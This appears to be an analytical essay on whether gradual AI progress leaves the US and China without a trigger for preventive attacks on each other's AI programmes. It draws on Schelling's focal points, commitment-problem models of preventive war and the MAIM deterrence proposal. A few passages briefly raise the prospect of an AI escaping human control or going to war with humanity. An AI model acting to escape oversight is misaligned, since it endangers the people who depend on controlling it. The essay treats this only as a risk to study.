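# Continuous AI Progress and the Missing Trigger for Preventive Action

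## Preventive action, AI progress and the question of a trigger

States have sometimes attacked a rival that was not about to attack them because they expected it to become too strong to resist later. Strategists call this preventive action. Other preventive attacks were considered but not carried out. In the early nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Some strategists now ask whether artificial intelligence could provoke preventive action again, with the United States or China attacking the other's AI programme for fear of falling behind for good.

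A government that fears a rival's growth still has to decide when to act. It often waits for a trigger, an event or crossed threshold that prompts it to act. AI that improves in many small steps may never produce one.

### Preventive action and preemption

A government acts preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is about to begin and wants to strike first. It acts preventively when it faces no imminent attack but would rather fight now than later on worse terms. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, deliberately defines prevention loosely as any action to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, by armed force or related means such as cyberattacks. Mueller adds that preemptive war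 may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

Preemption responds to a trigger, such as an enemy mobilising its army or putting its missiles on alert. With preventive action, a rival's growth can provide a motive for years without any such trigger, so something else has to determine when to act.

Preventive action against an AI programme could range from covert sabotage that passes for a technical fault, through open cyberattacks, to a missile strike on a data centre. Possible targets include chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. According to Mueller, the response to an attack depends especially on how destructive and outrageous it is and how easily the victim can trace it. Small, deniable attacks are less likely to provoke retaliation, but they may also achieve less.

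Even so, a trailing state may not want to attack. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach the most advanced AI first and then put it to better use themselves. In that case, espionage would be more useful to Beijing than sabotage, and an attack could be counterproductive.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in detail, and there is no agreed test for it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces RAND's research on the subject, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from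 roughly human level to far beyond it.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human labour, could drive a takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "intelligence recursion". In their illustration, 10,000 copies of an AI each do world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if all that labour only made overall progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

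Advocates of preventive action fear that such a process would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. It is uncertain whether AI could do this. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine systems that find hidden missile submarines and mobile launchers, which would expose a nuclear arsenal to a disarming first strike. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks no state could have much confidence in such a strike, because it would be immensely complex and impossible to test beforehand, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other ways to deliver a bomb.

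Fearon may well be right, but that might not matter if America's adversaries perceive a severe enough threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that such a perception could raise the risk of preventive action, even though an AI-driven shift in the balance of power may be technically impossible.

### Smooth, fast and visible are different things

People who call AI progress "gradual" may mean that it is smooth, that it is slow, or that everyone can see it coming. Progress is smooth, or continuous, when AI improves in many small steps without a large jump. Its speed is how much AI improves in a given time, and its visibility is how much of it rivals can observe and understand. These properties can occur in any combination. For example, smooth progress can be very fast, and a large jump can stay secret inside one laboratory.

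Recent AI progress has been smooth and fast. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top score has risen in a straight line, without sudden jumps, at 14 points a year. That is more than double the 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

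The individual steps are small enough to argue about. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 the following March, and OpenAI's o3 147.1 in April. Each model's margin of error overlaps with the next one's, so an analyst looking for the release that changed everything would have had trouble choosing. (What a point on the index is worth in military or economic terms is a further question, and a straight line on a scale of test scores need not mean a straight line in power.)

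Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats jumps in AI progress, its speed and its visibility as separate matters. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might catch China unawares, though it would be surprising given the steady trend so far. A very fast takeoff could be over before China reacts, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. If takeoff lasts months to years, Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond. But noticing also depends on Chinese espionage, and on whether influential people in China believe that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. Many appear to doubt it, so Beijing could know what American laboratories are doing and still misjudge the consequences.

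Delaney also argues that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence at which the United States would automatically win by arriving a week before China. A worried government should therefore watch the gap between the rivals rather than the absolute level of capability. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. This reasoning applies to one state's dominance over another, but not to an AI that escapes human control, a danger Delaney also lists, because such a system would threaten China however small the gap was.

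Faster AI progress can greatly widen the gap between two countries, even if progress is smooth and the laggard stays the same number of months behind. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 index points when progress runs at 6 points a year, and about 8 points when it runs at 14. If research ran ten times faster, as in the illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues, seven months would contain nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

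### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the debate responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open attack if that fails. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They want states to make it more stable through a clear escalation ladder, data centres far from cities, and inspections. Delaney divides the argument into three claims: that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it would then attack,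 and that the United States would back down. Delaney roughly estimates their probabilities at 70, 60 and 60 percent, which multiply to about 25 percent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the Cold War was stable because neither side could profitably strike first, whereas MAIM requires states to be always ready to do so. Critics also doubt that MAIM can have usable red lines, limits that are supposed to trigger a response when crossed.

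### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States is ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Yet Caixin Global (2026) reported the same month that Stanford's AI Index had the two countries' best models only 2.7 percent apart. Positions also shift quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). British and American government testers had already found it well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary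 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. A day later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, which would leave an attacker with no single Chinese project to disable.

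Washington still withholds the most advanced chips from China. It has eased controls on some lesser ones, such as Nvidia's H200 (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*), but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found H200 sales at an impasse around Trump and Xi's May summit. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their systems on American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this is not the only explanation for China's progress. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue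 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

### What a trigger does

A trigger can do several jobs, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows them all at work in one episode. In September President Kennedy warned publicly against Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba, which marked a limit that both sides recognised. In October an American spy plane photographed missile sites under construction, and the photographs convinced officials that the danger was real. The missiles were not yet ready to fire, so the work on the sites set a deadline. And when Kennedy described the sites on television, the news rallied support at home. (Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, so even a trigger this complete did not dictate the response.)

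These uses of a trigger have different requirements. A limit works only if the rival also knows about it, because it is meant to influence what the rival does. A warning can stay secret, since it only has to persuade the analysts and leaders who might act on it. To set a deadline, a government needs some estimate of when action will stop working. Winning support at home requires something that ordinary people can see and understand. Covert sabotage may need no public support, so a state could resort to it with a much weaker trigger than it would want before an open strike.

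With AI, the events that warn a government that a rival is pulling ahead may well differ from those that rouse the public. A jump in test scores could alarm intelligence analysts but not the public, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could enrage the public without showing whether China or the United States was pulling ahead. Mazarr expects a long series of such "threat moments", some of them very dangerous, but argues that none would open the way to one country's complete dominance.

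Gradual progress might affect the risk of war in three different ways. Mazarr thinks it lowers the risk, because superintelligence will arrive through so many small and uneven steps that no single moment will offer either side absolute dominance. Delaney raises the more worrying possibility that a state could build up a decisive advantage in steps too small to provoke a response, until its rival can no longer stop it. Tension could also rise steadily towards war during the long approach to superintelligence, as each side grows more fearful and less sure of the other's strength. This worry is close to Kreps's warning about miscalculation in a drawn-out period before AGI.

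## How focal points settle bargaining without words

Enemies sometimes keep to the same limit although neither has proposed it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this can happen in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter first published in 1957 as the essay "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War". His explanation centers on the focal point, an outcome that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it. The worry that gradual AI progress gives governments no clear moment to act relies heavily on this idea, but the idea applies to fewer decisions than it might seem.

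### Meeting without a plan

Schelling started with people who want to agree but cannot talk. In one puzzle, two people have to meet in New York on a certain day, and nobody has told them where or when. He tried this on a small group in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another puzzle, players called heads or tails and won a prize if they matched, and 36 of 42 chose heads. When players had to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 ticked the top left corner, compared with the two or three expected if they had ticked at random.

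None of these answers is right in itself. Noon is a good choice only because the other person will probably choose it too, and for the same reason. (Schelling suspected that poets might be better at this than logicians.)

Prominence helps an answer become a focal point, but the answer also has to be the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people maps and told them to imagine they had parachuted into the area and had to find a partner with the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads.

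The same thing can happen when the players want different outcomes. This is tacit bargaining, in which they have to reach an understanding through actions and expectations, without open negotiation. In one game, two players each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and got their money only if the claims added up to no more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, two commanders each drew on a map the line their troops would occupy. Each wanted as much land as possible, but they would have to fight if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen players on each side drew the line along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, so a commander who thought the river unfair had no equally obvious alternative.

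Extra information can make agreement harder. Schelling asked two players with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a tax of $25, again without talking. Twelve of 16 chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most players fell back on an equal split. A negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this by bringing in rival definitions of every term until that outcome no longer looks obvious. A state accused of crossing an AI threshold would find this easy, since there is no agreed test even for AGI.

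### Why the payoffs cannot choose

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, shows why people need such clues. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If a game has one equilibrium, rational players who understand each other should end up there, but many games have several.

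Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem with two people, A and B, who want the same valuable asset. Each must claim it or defer. The numbers below come from Myerson's teaching notes, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B claims | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **A defers** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

If A claims and B defers, neither has a reason to change. B gets nothing, but would lose 1 by fighting over the asset. The outcome where B claims and A defers is just as stable. The players' positions are identical, so the payoffs give no basis for choosing between these outcomes.

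In a third equilibrium, each player claims with 90 percent probability. They fight 81 percent of the time, and each gains nothing on average (0.9 × −1 plus 0.1 × 9). A custom, a coin toss or a respected arbitrator could help them avoid this. Nobody would have to enforce the result, because once both players expect A to claim, B does best by deferring.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Myerson recounts Schelling's reply that any such rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. It would then be another focal point, which players would follow because they expected others to.

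### Why limits in war are simple

Schelling thought that limited wars work in much the same way. Each side wants to win, but both want to avoid a much larger war, so they need a place to stop. An army that retreats to a river can make a stand there without seeming ready to retreat further. If it gives up the river, there may be no later line at which the enemy expects it to hold. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there for the same reason, while one who drops to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. The best argument for stopping at the obvious place may be that no other place stands out.

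For this reason Schelling argued that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not degree. In the Second World War, Japan used poison gas against Chinese troops, but the main powers fighting in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield. They could in theory have allowed some gas, perhaps only against soldiers or only in defence. But unlike a complete ban, any of those rules would have left open how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances, and the two sides had little chance of guessing the same answers.

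The Korean War had several limits of this sort. The fighting stayed in Korea, which has water on most sides and a river along most of its northern border. Neither side used nuclear weapons. The 38th parallel, an arbitrary line, became what Schelling calls a powerful focus for a stalemate. Both sides had crossed it earlier in the war, which shows that a conspicuous line does not stop an army that expects to win. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. It could have sent a small force, but would have struggled to convince anyone that the force would stay small.

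Nuclear weapons are the most useful case for thinking about AI because, by the time Schelling wrote, they already came in a wide, continuous range of sizes, some small enough for ground troops to use locally. Some strategists therefore argued that a small nuclear weapon was just another weapon. Schelling largely accepted the technical point but thought these strategists misunderstood how limits work. A shared expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons set them apart, and it mattered even if the smallest ones did no more damage than conventional explosives.

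Schelling proposed a test in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the means of delivery or anything else, in as much detail as they like. Schelling predicted that people who wrote simple limits would match others, while those who chose a particular size or distance would match few or none. The more varied the weapons became, the harder it would be to agree on any limit short of no use at all. After a first use, that limit would probably be much weaker in the next war.

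A continuous technology can still have a sharp limit if people share a convention about it. But the nuclear convention rests on no state having used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. States already use AI for many purposes, including military ones, so "no AI" cannot be the limit. A rule of "none" would have to apply to a narrower practice that outsiders could recognise, and the difficulty with red lines for AI is finding one.

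Schelling's cases support the theory less firmly than the puzzles do. Some limits that held were simple, but the cases do not show that they held because they were simple. Fear of retaliation could also explain why the powers in Europe avoided gas. Schelling also did not count the simple limits that failed. He claimed only to show where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, and did not estimate how likely the two sides were to reach one.

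### What later experiments found

Schelling called the people who tried the puzzles an "unscientific sample", and economists have since run more careful experiments. Mehta (1994), in *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, tested games in which the equilibria differ only in how the choices are labelled, so payoffs cannot guide the players. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a way to study how players choose. Participants first pick any item they like from a set, then guess what somebody else picked. Comparing these answers with choices in a real coordination game shows whether players merely follow what comes to mind or look for a rule that would help everyone match.

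Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used this method with students in San Diego, who won $5 if they chose the same item as a partner. Each student got the options on cards and shuffled them, so nobody could rely on their order. One set was two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Tianjin is the odd one out, and 64 percent chose it. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced Buchanan and Pierce, only 22 percent chose Tianjin. With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, the choices split 33, 29 and 38 percent, which is close to random.

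The students could tell which option was different. When asked to find the odd one out, 80 percent picked Tianjin from the set with Lincoln and Washington, and 92 percent picked Shanghai. But they did not use that difference to coordinate when several of the options were famous. If that carries over to governments, a long series of well-known AI milestones could be worse for coordination than a single obscure one.

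People may also look for focal points in different ways. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which Dutch and English participants had to coordinate on one of five cities. On the Dutch list, four cities were capitals, and 44 percent of participants chose the fifth, Mannheim. The English list was similar, with Calais as the odd one out, but 61 percent chose Paris. Because the lists differed, the comparison is only suggestive, but American and Chinese officials could well differ by at least as much.

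A more serious problem for Schelling's theory arises when the players prefer different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that conspicuous labels worked well when both players earned the same whichever option they matched on. In one version, participants were asked to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student and choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers. But when each player would earn slightly more from a different option, coordination often failed. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) note that a payoff difference of 2 percent was enough to push coordination below chance.

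Crawford and colleagues suspect that players think only a few steps ahead, and that some think further ahead than others. Suppose I expect you to choose your own favourite, so I choose it too. If you reason the same way about me, we both give up our favourites and still fail to match.

Schelling's figures support this. When heads and tails paid the same, two players drawn at random from the group would have matched about 75 percent of the time. In another version, heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails reversed the prizes. The players would then have matched about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. Schelling described the players as doing "substantially better than at random", which somewhat overstates a gain of about 8 percentage points.

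Higher stakes do not necessarily help either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination on the conspicuous label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when they were asymmetric. The asymmetric case matters for AI because almost any limit would suit one country better than the other. A freeze at today's level, for example, would preserve the American lead.

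Still, these experiments do not show that focal points are useless between rivals. Isoni and colleagues think the strongest reading of the 2008 result is too extreme. The players met once, in silence, and the worst that could happen was winning nothing. Governments can talk, watch each other for years and learn from earlier crises, and they stand to lose far more if they fail to coordinate. But their interests also differ by far more than 2 percent of a small prize.

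### Which decisions need a focal point

A state can take preventive action against a rival's AI programme without a focal point if it strikes alone, because it does not have to coordinate with its target. It has to believe that the danger is serious, that the attack will work and that waiting would be worse. It can act on a secret forecast or on a date chosen for military reasons, and surprise may even be an advantage. Its leaders do have to agree among themselves, and a dramatic event could help with that, but they can meet in private and someone can give the order.

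Deterrence works only if the target understands the limit beforehand. Myerson draws the odd implication that a state has to coordinate with the adversary it wants to deter. If the terms of the threat are vague, the state that made it will be tempted to decide that the latest case falls outside them.

Myerson's example is the Athenian attack on Melos in the Peloponnesian War. Athens could have had a reputation for subjugating every island in the Aegean, or only those settled by Ionians. The Melians were Dorians and hoped for the narrower rule. The Athenians destroyed Melos because they believed the other islands expected the broader rule and would revolt if Melos went free. MAIM depends on a similar shared understanding, since its threats of sabotage are supposed to stop a bid for dominance before anyone has to carry them out.

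A state also needs shared expectations if it wants its attack to stay limited. Schelling points out that the place where one country attacks another suggests a boundary for the fighting. Retaliation somewhere else is harder to contain, because the country it hits has to guess the new limits. Preventive action has the same problem, since no earlier attack has suggested a boundary. If China bombed a data centre in Virginia, it would cross the border of a nuclear power, one of the clearest lines there is, and American leaders would have to work out whether it meant to stop at one building. A cyberattack that did no physical damage might be easier to contain, if the victim could tell that this limit was intended. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a war between humans and AI systems could escalate because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to which matching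 limits could apply.

Suppose that two allies would each gain 50 by acting together against a rival. If only one acts, it gets 0 and the other gets 40, and if both hold back, they get 20 each. (Myerson uses these numbers for a different story.) Acting together and holding back together are both equilibria. Each ally should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. A shocking event could raise both allies' confidence at once, because each would know that the other had seen it. Schelling says something similar about revolts, where people need a signal so clear that each can count on the others to act on it.

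Unlike the parachutists, allies can talk, so they need focal points less, but focal points still matter in open negotiations. The countries that paid for UNRRA, the Allied relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 percent of national product. Schelling concedes that the United States had wanted this formula anyway. A coalition deciding how much AI progress is too much may likewise settle on a round number, whatever its technical merits.

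If gradual AI progress provides no focal point, allies lose a shared signal to act, which makes a joint attack less likely. But rivals also lose a shared limit, so one of them can more easily go too far without realising it, and a small attack can more easily turn into a large war. Without that limit, a state can also use salami tactics, making a large gain through steps that are each too small to provoke a response. The overall effect depends on whether the main danger is a coalition that acts together or a frightened state that acts alone. For the United States and China, a state acting alone seems the greater worry, since either could attack without much help.

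Governments may be able to create a focal point where none exists. One of Schelling's parachutists might remark during the flight, before either expects to jump, that the highest hill in sight would be the place to meet on the ground. The other might think this a stupid idea because climbing hurts, but after the jump both would probably head for the hill. Similarly, one government could announce a limit that would hold without the other's agreement, as long as nobody has proposed a competing one. But Schelling also saw that a government might refuse even to discuss limits, because an enemy that believes any war would be impossible to contain may be less willing to start one.

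## When a gradual shift in power gives a reason to attack

A state that attacks alone doesn't need a focal point, but it still has to believe that waiting would be worse. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that see power shifting should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained that they might fail because of the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

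### Promises that a stronger state would break

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and unsettled Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but once stronger it could have broken the promise, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks the deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not blame the war on this alone, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, though fear of decline made them more willing to risk being wrong.

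A declining state can have a reason to attack even if it does not expect to be attacked. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990. In Fearon's interpretation, the United States fought to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to dictate terms later.

A gradual shift in power can give a state a reason to attack even if neither side is mistaken or especially greedy. In the basic model, both states know how strong the other is and how strong it will become. The declining state acts on this forecast, so it can have a reason to attack without any triggering event.

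### A condition for preventive war

A small model shows when a forecast loss of power gives a state a reason to attack. Two states share a fixed amount of benefits every year, such as income from trade or territory. The model sets the total value of these benefits over all years to 1 and discounts later years by a factor δ per year. At δ = 0.95, next year's benefits are worth 95 percent of this year's, and this year's make up 5 percent of the total. If the states fight, the winner takes all the benefits from then on, but the war destroys a share *c* of them. The rising state's chance of winning a war in year *t* is *p(t)*.

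By fighting today, the declining state can expect (1 − *p(t)*) × (1 − *c*). Suppose it waits *k* years instead. The rising state can hand over all the benefits in the meantime, but it has nothing more to give. In year *k* it could fight for *p(t+k)* × (1 − *c*) of what remains, so it will not settle for less, whatever it promised earlier. Valued from today, that leaves the declining state at most 1 − δᵏ × *p(t+k)* × (1 − *c*). War is better than this if, for some number of years *k*,

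δᵏ × *p(t+k)* − *p(t)* > *c* / (1 − *c*)

The left side is the rival's gain in power, discounted for the wait, and the right side depends only on how destructive war is. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived the version in which *k* is a single period.

If a war destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 0.25. The table gives the left side of the condition when the rising state's chance of winning climbs evenly from 0.5 to 0.9.

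| Length of the rise | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 3 years | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 4 years | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 8 years | 0.10 | 0.33 |

With δ at 0.95, a rise leads to war if it takes less than about three and a half years. For a more patient state, with δ at 0.99, the threshold is about 18 years.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how AI would change the odds in a war between the United States and China, and the result depends heavily on *c*. If war destroyed 30 percent of the value, even the one-year rise would be below the threshold. If it destroyed half, the threshold would be 1, which no shift in power can exceed. This is a good reason to doubt that nuclear powers would fight over AI, and Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms.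 But in the model, survival counts as just another share of the benefits. Patell and Guest point out that a government might risk nuclear war to avoid what it sees as a threat to its country's existence.

### One jump or twelve small steps

In the one-year example, the rising state's power could jump once at the end of the year or climb a little every month. The left side is 0.36 either way, because it compares only the start and end of the year. In this model, spreading the shift over smaller steps therefore doesn't prevent war unless the shift also takes longer.

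Even when the shift in power is spread over twelve monthly steps, the declining state does better to attack at once. Each month adds about 0.033 to the rising state's chance of winning, so the declining state loses 2.7 percent of the total value. The most it could receive for waiting is one month's benefits, or about 0.4 percent.

Powell's one-period test would miss this war if the periods were months, since the shift in any single month is only about 0.03. Powell attributes war to "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power", and it would be easy to conclude that a smooth rise is safe. Krainin (2015) looked at long-term shifts and found that a relatively slow but persistent one can cause preventive war, even though each period's shift is small. The two results are compatible. Powell's condition is enough to cause war, but war can also happen without it. (In a 1996 model by Fearon,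 a series of small concessions does not lead to war, but there the concessions themselves shift the power.)

Krainin also found that the war may be delayed. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning stays at 0.5 for ten years and then climbs to 0.9 within one year. The left side of the condition is about 0.01 at the start and 0.36 just before the climb. The declining state loses nothing by waiting until then, so it attacks shortly before the climb. Governments might reason similarly if they expected modest AI progress until AI systems took over AI research. The trailing state would then time its attack by the stage of AI development, and would not need a dramatic event to mark that stage.

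When power rises at a steady rate, the reason to attack is strongest at the start and then fades. Four months into the one-year rise, the left side has fallen to 0.24, so war is no longer worthwhile even though two-thirds of the rise remains. A government that waited for firm evidence could therefore miss the period when attacking was worthwhile.

However, the condition makes peace easier to sustain by assuming that the rising state will later keep only what it could have won by fighting and leave its rival everything the two save by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets the terms and keeps those savings. With the same numbers, fighting at the start of an eight-year rise is then worth 0.400 of the total value to the declining state. Taking all the benefits for a year and living on the rival's terms afterwards is worth 0.392, so even this slow rise leads to war, though only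 narrowly. The dividing line moves from three and a half years to about ten. In the one-year rise, the reason to attack lasts almost to the end instead of fading after a few months. How slow a rise must be to avoid war therefore depends heavily on the terms the declining state expects later.

A slow rivalry can also become dangerous because it is expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He thought Americans might then have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate", without waiting for a Soviet provocation.

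### Paying a rival to wait

The rising state also wants to avoid war, and it would willingly make the necessary concessions if it could make them early enough. In the one-year example, on the generous terms, it would have to hand over all of the first year's benefits plus about 1.7 years' worth more. A state that could borrow against its future wealth might manage this. It could also give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example of this. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which, in his reading, weakened the motive for preventive war.

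With AI, the equivalent might be sharing advanced chips or access to the best models. American export controls do roughly the opposite. A leading state could instead promise not to use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival, which Patell and Guest call restraint. They identify two problems with such promises. A penalty for breaking one might look large today but be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States gained from it.

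The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that other countries can normally punish a treaty-breaker by cutting trade and military cooperation, but could not do so effectively against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Its author thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain that advantage. If so, the commitment problem would be worse than in most historical cases, because the rising state would both gain better odds in a war and escape the usual punishment for breaking its word.

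### Evidence from experiments and past wars

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory in *Preventive Wars* with a two-stage laboratory game. At each stage, a rising player offers a declining player part of a prize worth 1, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight at either stage decides who gets both prizes, and each player pays a cost for fighting. The declining player would probably win a fight at the first stage and lose one at the second. Since no promise about the second stage is binding, the rising player can credibly offer at most the whole first prize. For example, a declining player with an 80 percent chance of winning and a fighting cost of 0.3 would expect 1.3 from an early fight, so it should refuse even the whole first prize.

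Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising player could commit to a second-stage offer. This supports the theory, but the differences were much less sharp than it predicts. Players also fought less when they could exchange messages and when they were paired repeatedly with the same partner. When fighting was very costly, it almost disappeared as long as the first offer was large enough. These results are mildly encouraging, because the United States and China can talk, deal with each other repeatedly and can do each other terrible damage. However, the players had far less at stake than the two countries do.

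Testing the theory on real wars is harder, because it concerns what leaders expected as well as what happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power as a measure of expectations. The more a state's expected chance of winning a future war increased, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. So the motive seems to be real, but a higher probability of war can still be low, and a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

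### Doubtful and mistaken forecasts

The basic model assumes that both states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in the new model, but fewer, which suggests the older models predict too much war.

Doubt about whether power will shift weakens the reason to attack. Suppose the declining state in the one-year example thinks its rival's chance of winning will either rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.5. On the generous terms, it should fight only if it considers the rise more than 72 percent likely. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage against them. A government that was 90 percent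 sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be 73 percent sure of all three, which is barely above the threshold.

But if the rising state will set the terms later, even a 10 percent chance of the rise is enough to give the declining state a reason to attack. The declining state then expects no more from a future peace than it could get by fighting, so it gives up little by going to war except this year's benefits. Doubt about the rise therefore does much more to prevent war when the weaker side expects decent treatment. This gives the leading state a reason to offer good terms even if it cannot guarantee them forever.

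Better information about a rival can lead to war. Powell argues that this happened to Britain in 1939. While British leaders were uncertain about Hitler, they made concessions in the hope of satisfying Germany. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they went to war because they had grown increasingly confident that no concession they could accept would be enough. Similarly, proof that a rival's AI programme was about to succeed could lead a worried government to attack.

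A state that wrongly expects its rival to race ahead has the same motive to attack as a state whose expectation is correct. The rival would find it hard to correct the mistake by denying it, because a state that really was racing ahead would also deny it.

Mistakes about present strength can also lead to war. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon notes that the Japanese could not simply correct the Russians, because mere claims would not have convinced them and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. A government with a secret lead in AI would have a similar difficulty, since proving the lead could help rivals copy it or show them what to sabotage.

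### Sabotage that buys time

A state that fears decline could use covert sabotage instead of going to war. Sabotage of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as degrading a rival's training run, would destroy far less than war. If it destroyed only 2 percent of the value, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, and even the eight-year rise would exceed it on the generous terms.

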